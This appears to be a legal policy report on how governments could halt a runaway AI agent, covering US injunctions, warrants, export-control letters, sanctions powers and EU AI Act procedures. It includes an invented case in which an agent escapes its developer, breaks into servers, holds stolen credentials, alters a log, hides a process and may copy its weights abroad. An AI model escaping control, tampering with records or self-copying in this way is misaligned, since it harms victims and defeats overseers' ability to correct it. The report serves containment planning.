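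Federal lawyers could ask a judge for an injunction even if no statute specifically authorizes one. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a rail strike that was blocking interstate commerce and the mail. Judges have been wary of extending that case, and they ordinarily won't issue an injunction just to prevent a crime. The argument would be much stronger if the system were shutting down ports or hospitals than if it had copied one company's records.

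### State attorneys general and victims

California's Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these difficulties. It allows an injunction against a business that "has engaged" in an unfair act, so the attorney general need not prove that another intrusion is imminent, although the case for an urgent restraining order still depends on a continuing danger. The attorney general usually does not have to prove intent either. Alston & Bird notes that a defendant in a California civil case generally cannot avoid liability solely because its AI acted autonomously.

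A state court can act almost as quickly as a federal one, and California's procedure allows for an order within two days. The applicant must normally notify the other side by 10:00 a.m. on the court day before an emergency hearing, though a judge can shorten this notice in exceptional circumstances. If the judge issues a restraining order without full notice, a further hearing must follow within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause. California took far longer to seek an injunction against OpenAI, but the delay came from its decision about when to sue.

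A victim can ask for an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if its damage or loss meets the law's threshold, which for most companies means losses of at least $5,000 in a year. A government body can also be a victim under the Act, so a federal agency could sue over an attack on its own servers. The Act does not give the Justice Department a similar right to sue on behalf of a private company.

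The closest test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords. According to Alston & Bird, a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, focusing on the continued access after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The court did not require a person to have directed each visit. That reasoning would help other victims, but Perplexity had deliberately sent its agent to Amazon, whereas a developer trying to recall a stray agent could deny intending any access. As of July 2026, the injunction was on hold while Perplexity appealed.

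### Search and seizure warrants

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets investigators with a warrant seize evidence and property used to commit a crime. Seizing a server stops any AI agent running on it, and the owner gets no hearing beforehand. But a warrant authorises only one search and seizure, normally within 14 days, whereas an injunction requires the company to keep complying. If the developer restarted the AI agent on another machine, investigators would need a new warrant, and each application would raise the same doubt about whether an unintended break-in is a crime.

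Magistrates can usually authorise searches only within their own district, but a 2016 amendment to Rule 41 added two exceptions for remote searches. A magistrate in a district connected with the crime can authorise agents to search a computer remotely, wherever it is, if someone has used technology to conceal its location. One warrant can also cover remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts if agents are investigating certain offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, though they can often do this after the search.

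The FBI has used such warrants to delete malicious software from computers whose owners had not asked for help. In April 2021 it removed web shells, small programs that let an intruder return, from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft Exchange email software. The agency copied each web shell as evidence and commanded the server to delete it. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious files.

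A larger operation ended in January 2025, when the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program used by hackers working for China, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French investigators had gained access to a server that controlled the infected machines. PlugX had a self-delete command, which the FBI tested before sending it. The operation required nine warrants and lasted about five months.

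This method could remove files that an agent had left behind, if investigators knew what the files looked like. The developer's logs might list every script the agent wrote and every machine it entered, which hackers would not volunteer. But removal could be harder than it was for PlugX, a standard program with a known removal method, because an agent can write a different script for each machine and give it an ordinary name. The agent may also hold stolen passwords or cloud keys, which keep working until the account's owner cancels them, even if the FBI deletes the script.

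The method is weaker still against an agent that is running and can respond. Deleting one file may alert the agent or leave a second copy untouched. In the Exchange and PlugX operations, investigators could easily show a crime because they knew that human hackers had broken in deliberately. A crime may be harder to show after an accidental escape, so the computer owners' consent would be a safer legal basis than a remote warrant, provided there are few enough owners to contact individually.

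### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force can help the department choose quickly between a civil suit and a warrant, or prepare both. Its members include the FBI and the criminal, civil and national-security divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force cannot issue an order or fill the gap in the fraud statute.

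The risk that prosecutors will wait for the task force's permission seems manageable. The National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement in the task force's founding memo, though it predicts that notifying the task force will slow some investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that prosecutors can skip notification if public safety is under imminent threat or evidence could be lost. A runaway AI agent would usually create one of those conditions.

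On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, prepared with the task force, on how prosecutors should judge companies' efforts to prevent AI misconduct. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors can treat early detection that allows a company to fix and report a problem promptly as strong evidence that its controls worked. A company that stops its agent at the government's request would therefore be in a better position if prosecutors later considered charges, which may help persuade it to cooperate.

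The same document could make it harder to get an injunction for fraud or hacking. It tells prosecutors that using AI does not change the elements of an offence and that a system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026). A developer's lawyers would quote that in court. The statement is sound criminal law, but it does little to help the department when a system is dangerous and nobody has committed a crime. An executive order in June 2026 has the same limit. According to Alston & Bird, it told the department to prioritise hacking cases involving autonomous agents but did not create any new right to sue.

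### The missing process in the invented case

Suppose that by 09:00 on Thursday 10 December the developer still hasn't found the process. It is searching in good faith but refuses to pause its other research on the model, and investigators suspect that the missing process still depends on that model.

An agent consists of a model that generates commands and a fairly small program that carries them out. The program could be almost anywhere, but a model of this size needs a large group of specialised chips. If the only running copies of the model are on the developer's machines, pausing them all would cut off new commands to the program even if nobody can find it, though it could still finish any script it had already started. If the agent has copied the model's weights to someone else's machines, an order against the developer will not stop that copy.

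California's attorney general has the best route to a pause. He could notify the developer before 10:00 on Thursday and ask a state judge on Friday for a restraining order under the Unfair Competition Law. The altered log and the missing process would support the claim that running the model without a reliable record of its actions is unfair and still dangerous. The developer would reply that a research accident is not a business practice and that the victims are in Texas and Ireland. The first point is arguable, but the second is weaker because the decisions about how to run and monitor the agent were made in California.

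The order should be narrow enough for a cautious judge to sign. It could require the developer to stop every running copy of the model except the isolated one that investigators are testing, cancel every credential the agent held, and report under oath each day on the search. A pause of a few days would delay some of the developer's research, which is a modest burden compared with another break-in.

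The federal alternatives are worse in this case. The Justice Department would struggle to call the developer's conduct fraud, because the developer told the parcel company about the breach within six hours. The FTC could argue that the theft of 40,000 customers' records injured consumers, but it would need a vote of its commissioners and probably more time. The parcel company's $3 million in damage easily exceeds the loss threshold for a hacking claim. The company should send the developer a written notice that the agent has no permission to enter the company's systems, though intent would still be in question.

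Investigators may not need a warrant to remove the process once they find it, because the parcel company can consent to a search of its Texas servers. Irish authorities would have to deal with the machines in Ireland. The five-district rule does not apply, because the only American machines known to be affected outside the developer are in Texas. The rule on concealed computers may allow a remote search if the agent has hidden its location behind a chain of relay servers, but not if its location is merely unknown. A judge would also have to find probable cause of a crime.

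## Stopping the system in the United States with national-security powers

The US government is known to have taken a frontier model offline only once, and it did so by letter, without going to a judge. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours.

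A restraining order would probably take longer than another letter like Lutnick's, but such a letter would do much less against a runaway system that a company uses only internally. Lutnick's letter controlled who could receive the models but did not address whether Anthropic could run them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests.

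Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's filters. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with Bessent, Lutnick and other officials, according to the Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report. They did not agree, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time.

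The Anthropic export controls directive was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The department sends these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The process is quick because it requires no public rulemaking, and export regulations let officials give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

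Lutnick's letter was far broader than usual. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence to send the models to any country or give them to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The term "foreign person" covers foreign companies and, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The licence requirement therefore applied to giving the models to some people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff.

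The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could comply safely only by cutting everyone off, so American users lost access to the models even though the letter did not restrict them. Officials may have wanted this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the controls were meant to force a complete takedown.

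### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess the report, wrote that the researchers had given Fable 5 flawed code, asked it to "fix this code", and then turned its answers into test scripts by hand. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that she did not consider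 this a bypass.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this technique, but most of it comes from Anthropic or someone it chose, and the government has published none. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company.

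The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with Anthropic's position says the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier notice of a security threat. Officials say they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company. Both accounts could be partly true if the officials were counting from Jassy's call on Thursday, since Anthropic first heard from them on Friday.

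Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing institute. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear which CAISI finding justified an emergency order.

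Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members had asked Lutnick whether the Commerce Department had completed the interagency and public-notice steps that the law requires before it treats something as an "emerging technology". Kessler's explanation does not fully answer them, because those steps concern which technologies the department may control, and Kessler was describing how it issues a letter.

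### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

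The withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

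The firm also contrasts the episode with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not use the voluntary route. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the government asked it to. The June letter is good evidence that a company will obey such an order within hours and then negotiate, but much weaker evidence that the order was lawful, because Anthropic complied and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after an Anthropic customer sued.

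### The legal reasoning

The letter was lawful only if four things were true:

1. The law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by private letter.
2. The model is an item that export rules cover.
3. Giving a foreign person access to the model counts as exporting it.
4. The risk is one that the department's chosen provisions cover.

Lutnick relied on two provisions for authority to write the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Nobody seriously doubts that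 BIS can send such letters in general, but an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used section 4817(b)(1) before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

**The model as a controlled item.** Export rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's weights fit these categories more easily than its other parts. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the control list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule. A regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the entry, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

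That removal does not rule out another letter, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not limit the control to weights or source code, which Mayer Brown calls novel. The letter also did not identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly needed to develop or use.

Export rules generally don't cover software that a company has published without restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this exception might have helped Anthropic. The defence looks weak, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and never published a copy that others could run. A developer that has kept its model to itself could not use the exception.

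Sending an item out of the country is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls the second a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to that person's home country. Giving a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of a model's weights would probably count as a deemed export to France.

When a customer sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer receives an answer but never the weights. The essay in the Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a "release" is a considerable stretch. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if the customer received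 no technology or source code.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code, the version that people write and read, though with difficulty. The regulations still expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a release.

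This is a persuasive argument about people using the model inside the United States. Object code is still an item a company can export by sending it abroad, but a remote user abroad receives neither the program nor the weights.

Congress has also acted as though the power did not exist. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending in June. The November regulation addresses remote computing by controlling the hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS therefore did not have to claim that every remote session is an export.

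*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another route, in which a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if, for example, it contained information needed to build software for cyberattacks. A user clearly receives the answer, so there would be no dispute over whether it was released. But most answers contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs and that a future answer is only potential access.

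Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the stated fear of diversion to those countries. That fear does not explain a ban on an engineer from Canada. The letter would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the countries listed in the section, although Anthropic might still have had to disconnect everyone to comply.

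Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein was writing before Bloomberg published the letter's text, and he also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The letter's legal basis was strong for weights leaving the country, reasonably strong for weights shown to foreign staff, and weak for ordinary users.

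### Sending the same letter about an internal system

A model in internal deployment has no outside customers, so the weakest part of the June order would matter less. Under the strongest parts, which would still apply, Commerce could require a licence before the developer copied the weights to a foreign data centre, shared them with an overseas office or let foreign staff in California handle them.

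None of this would require the developer to stop the model. American citizens and permanent residents on its staff could lawfully keep it running on American machines. The June shutdown happened because Anthropic could not sort an enormous number of users by nationality. But a developer can quickly sort a few hundred employees, because it already has their immigration records. An employer that sponsors foreign engineers for several common work visas must even certify whether it needs an export licence to share technology with them.

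The ban on foreign staff could still slow the developer down. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories at up to 70%. Many of these engineers are citizens or permanent residents and can keep working, so the paper overstates the effect when it argues that a ban locks most of them out. But the engineers it does exclude may include the people best able to find a runaway agent, as Rozenshtein warned in June. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks after the original order. An emergency letter should contain that exemption from the start.

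The question about customers' remote access also applies to foreign staff who give the model instructions but don't handle its weights. A developer could even argue that sharing weights with foreign staff in the United States is not a deemed export, because weights resemble object code in that a computer runs them and no human can read them. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, but no court has settled the point.

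*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes one export rule that binds Americans directly. Section 744.6 of the regulations requires US persons to get a licence to "support" certain activities, including the development of weapons of mass destruction and the work of some foreign military intelligence services. "Support" covers almost any help, but running an internal research agent does not in itself help with these activities. BIS could therefore use the rule only if the agent's work was reaching people engaged in them.

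A letter can also do little to stop an agent from copying its own weights abroad, because the agent will not apply for a licence. The developer might face penalties afterwards, since civil liability under export rules does not generally require intent. BIS may have more success with the owner of the foreign machine that holds the weights. American export rules still apply to American items overseas, so the bureau can tell a foreign hosting company that it needs a licence before passing the weights on.

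Officials may still be able to use the letter to persuade a reluctant developer to pause. A company that sells other models has a lot to lose if they become subject to a licence requirement, and officials could offer not to impose one if the company stopped the internal model. This would be quick, but the government would be using an export power to obtain a pause that the power does not let it order.

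### Sanctions and foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. An asset freeze takes effect immediately, without a hearing.

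The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be a powerful tool against a foreign actor. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The government could act similarly against a Chinese developer whose agent was attacking American networks. It might also use IEEPA if a foreign intelligence service had stolen an American model or taken control of one.

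An American company's agent that escapes from an American laboratory is a domestic threat, even if some of its victims are abroad. The emergency that President Obama declared over malicious cyber activity in 2015 concerns activity from outside the country, and President Trump limited its sanctions to foreign persons in 2025. Foreign investors in the developer might supply the required foreign interest in property, but they would not make the threat foreign.

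The Act also prevents the president from regulating "informational materials", such as publications and films. Federal judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. According to the Harvard essay, Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. The argument is weaker for an unreleased agent that is breaking into servers, because the government would be restricting what the system does rather than what anyone can read.

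In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, because the president's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The ruling would have a limited effect on an order to stop an AI system. An order against a foreign-controlled agent would rest on the separate power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, which the ruling left in place. But three of the six justices in the majority said that Congress must clearly authorise executive action of such economic importance. A developer would cite that reasoning if a president extended the Act to a domestic accident.

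### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its main powers to direct industry are in Title I, separate from the information-gathering power in section 705. Under Title I, the president can require a company to fill government orders before others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. Rozenshtein finds it uncertain whether the law would support even a demand that Anthropic supply its existing model on different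 terms, because Congress designed these powers for steel mills and tank factories.

Using the Defense Production Act to demand that a company stop a system would be unusual, since the Act is meant to get goods produced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the government used Title I to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. *Existing Authorities* suggests that the government could order a company to prioritize other work over a dangerous model, or allocate computing capacity away from the developer. The memo calls such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

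The order would also be an awkward way to stop an agent. A developer that had to turn over 10,000 chips to the government could keep running the agent on the chips it had left. To stop the agent, officials would have to take all the computing capacity suitable for running it, and it might be running on someone else's machine. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse decades ago.

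Title I may have lapsed along with section 705, because the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September. Section 708, which doesn't expire with them, protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. If several developers found the same dangerous behaviour in their models, section 708 could let them agree to pause together, but it would not bind a developer that refused to join.

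### The Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the president close communications facilities or take control of them. The president can use this power over radio stations and some other transmitting devices after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

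Data centres communicate mostly through cables, so a president would usually need the stricter power over wire communications, which requires at least a threat of war. A hostile state's cyberattack might meet that test, but one company's accident would not. Even if the power applied, the president could cut a data centre's outside connections but would have no clear authority over the computers inside. Cutting the connections could contain an agent that had not yet copied itself elsewhere, but it would also disconnect every other customer in the building.

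Congress wrote this power with telephone exchanges and broadcasters in mind, and President Roosevelt applied it to radio stations after the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Existing Authorities* lists it among the less promising tools for AI. A president who tried to use it on a data centre would have almost no precedent.

### Supply-chain-risk designations

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act but instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied to companies such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

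One federal law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military and intelligence systems. Another lets agencies keep a product out of federal information systems or order its removal. Both address the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert something the government uses.

These powers are useful when a dangerous agent is already running inside a federal agency. They can't stop a company from using its own model in its laboratory, and a research model that nobody sells may not be in any federal system. Designating the company's other products would lose the company government business, which could add to the pressure to cooperate, but an escaped agent may not count as sabotage by an adversary.

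### Declaring an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares a national emergency and requires him to name the statutes he intends to use. The Act itself gives him no general power to issue orders. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto.

Declaring a national emergency activates special powers in more than a hundred statutes. These cover matters such as military construction, public health and transport, and none gives a general power to switch off a private computer system. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) comes closest, but it requires a foreign threat.

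A president could claim that the Constitution lets him act without a statute. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. A court might be more sympathetic to a brief shutdown while an AI agent was disabling hospitals, but an official would be unwise to rely on that.

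### The powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | What the government can order | Effect on a model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce finds an unacceptable risk that its export rules cover | A licence before any export, including release to foreign persons in the US | Keeps weights in the country and probably away from foreign staff; American staff can keep running the model |
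| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | A freeze or ban on dealings in property with a foreign interest | Strong if a foreign power controls the developer or agent; otherwise almost none |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A national-defence need, if the Act is still in force | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Could take computing capacity from the developer, but no president has used it this way |
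| Communications Act, section 706 | For wire, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | Closure or government control of communications facilities | Might cut the data centre's connections; the model could keep running |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A risk of sabotage or subversion in systems the government uses | Exclusion from federal contracts or removal from federal systems | None directly |
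| National Emergencies Act | The president's declaration | Nothing by itself; it activates powers in other statutes | None directly |

### National-security powers in the invented case

The Commerce Department could send the developer an "is informed" letter on the afternoon of Thursday 10 December, before California's attorney general gets a hearing on his restraining order.

The department would first need grounds for the letter. The agent has entered servers in Ireland, which is not one of the countries in section 744.22, and nobody has found a link to a foreign military. Officials could argue that an agent at large with stolen credentials might expose the weights to Chinese or Russian intelligence. This is conceivable, but little evidence supports it so far. They could instead rely on the emerging-technology provision, but they would then face the House members' question about interagency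 steps.

A cautious letter would cover only the weights and source code, forbidding the developer to move them abroad without a licence. It would exempt the foreign engineers who are searching for the process. This would stop the developer from moving its research to an overseas data centre to avoid the California court. The developer could continue the research at home with American staff, so the attorney general should still seek his order.

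If investigators found a copy of the weights in Ireland, BIS could notify the hosting company that it must not transfer them further. The company could still run the copy there, so Irish authorities or the company would have to shut it down.

The other powers do not fit these facts. There is no threat of war, the government does not use the model, and the threat began in a California laboratory. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service had taken control of the agent during its nine days at large would most strengthen the government's case. The president could then declare an emergency under IEEPA and prohibit dealings with that service, including any payment or computing power that kept the agent running. The order could apply to an American cloud provider that was unknowingly hosting the missing process. It would still be hard to apply to the developer's own research, because that would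 remain an American company's use of its own model.

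## Stopping the system in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and China

An order from a California judge binds the developer but does not shut down a copy of the model that someone else is running in Dublin or Sydney. Governments outside the United States have their own powers to stop an AI system, but almost all of these powers depend on something inside the country, such as a product on sale there, residents' personal data or a machine in a local data centre. They work much better against an agent on local servers than against a model that directs the agent from a foreign laboratory.

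### The European Commission and general-purpose models

The EU enforces its AI Act through what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls a hybrid model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

The Commission's main power to stop a model is Article 93. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows it to request three kinds of measure from the model's provider:

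- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so a request has much of the force of an order.

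The list is poorly suited to a runaway internal agent. The first item covers only Articles 53 and 54, but the most relevant duties are in Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risk and keep their models secure. The second item lets the Commission demand a fix only after it has evaluated the model. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, but a developer that has never offered the model to anyone has nothing to withdraw.

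The AI Office can also start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision. This may be the quickest way to stop the system if the company cooperates, because a promise to keep the model switched off would become enforceable once the Commission adopted the decision.

Since 10 August 2026 the Commission has also claimed an emergency power. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The provider must appear to have broken the Act, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can skip that step if the matter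 is too urgent, so an order could come within days. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures.

A developer could dispute whether this power exists. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and an order keeping a model off the market seems to go beyond procedure. The EU put the Commission's interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself.

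The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the governing regulation did not mention them. But that regulation already let the Commission order companies to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 only lets it make requests. The developer has the better argument, though few companies would want to test it before their agent was contained.

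The regulation allows interim orders "before opening proceedings", which probably means that the Commission need not wait until it opens a formal case. Read literally, however, the wording means that the Commission loses the power once it opens one.

The Commission's full enforcement powers will apply only from August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

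### AI systems under the AI Act

An agent is an AI system as well as a use of a model, so a second set of powers applies to it. Which authority holds those powers depends on who built the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe, a national authority would have handled it, because Cursor built the agent and Anthropic trained the model. The AI Office would supervise an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model.

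The Omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes dangerous toys and appliances from sale. The office can therefore require a company to make a product inoperable, which is the closest power in the Act to switching a system off. Its inspectors can also enter and seal business premises, but only in the Union.

National authorities follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, which the AI Office can also use for the systems it supervises:

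1. An authority with good reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country.
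4. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the law treats the ban as justified.

An authority could set a deadline of a few hours, but it must first find that the system breaks the Act, and few of the Act's rules will apply to an internal agent until late 2027. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. A recital in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, limits the procedure to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or in breach of the transparency rules. An agent that does research and then breaks into a server probably fits none of these categories. The AI Office's strongest powers therefore apply to AI systems, while the most relevant duties apply to models, and it cannot simply combine the two.

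A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. That is too long in an emergency, so officials should phone the office as well as file the formal request. The office must notify the national authority before it restricts a system in that country.

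### Binding instructions under NIS2

The NIS2 cybersecurity directive lets national authorities act faster against the companies it covers, by issuing binding instructions with a deadline. For "essential" companies, which include large energy and banking firms, the instructions can require anything necessary to prevent or remedy an incident. For "important" companies, they can require the company to correct deficiencies or violations. The authority must normally show the company its preliminary findings and allow time for a reply, but it can skip this step if the delay would obstruct an immediate response.

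An instruction could require a power company to disconnect a server that an agent had entered. The directive sets no maximum duration, and officials don't have to show that anyone intended the intrusion.

The NIS2 directive lists cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services among its categories, but not AI developers. An authority might therefore be able to instruct a hosting company to isolate a rented machine with a runaway agent on it. A data centre that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes falls outside the data-centre category, so NIS2 is most useful after an agent has left its developer's machines.

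### Data-protection bans

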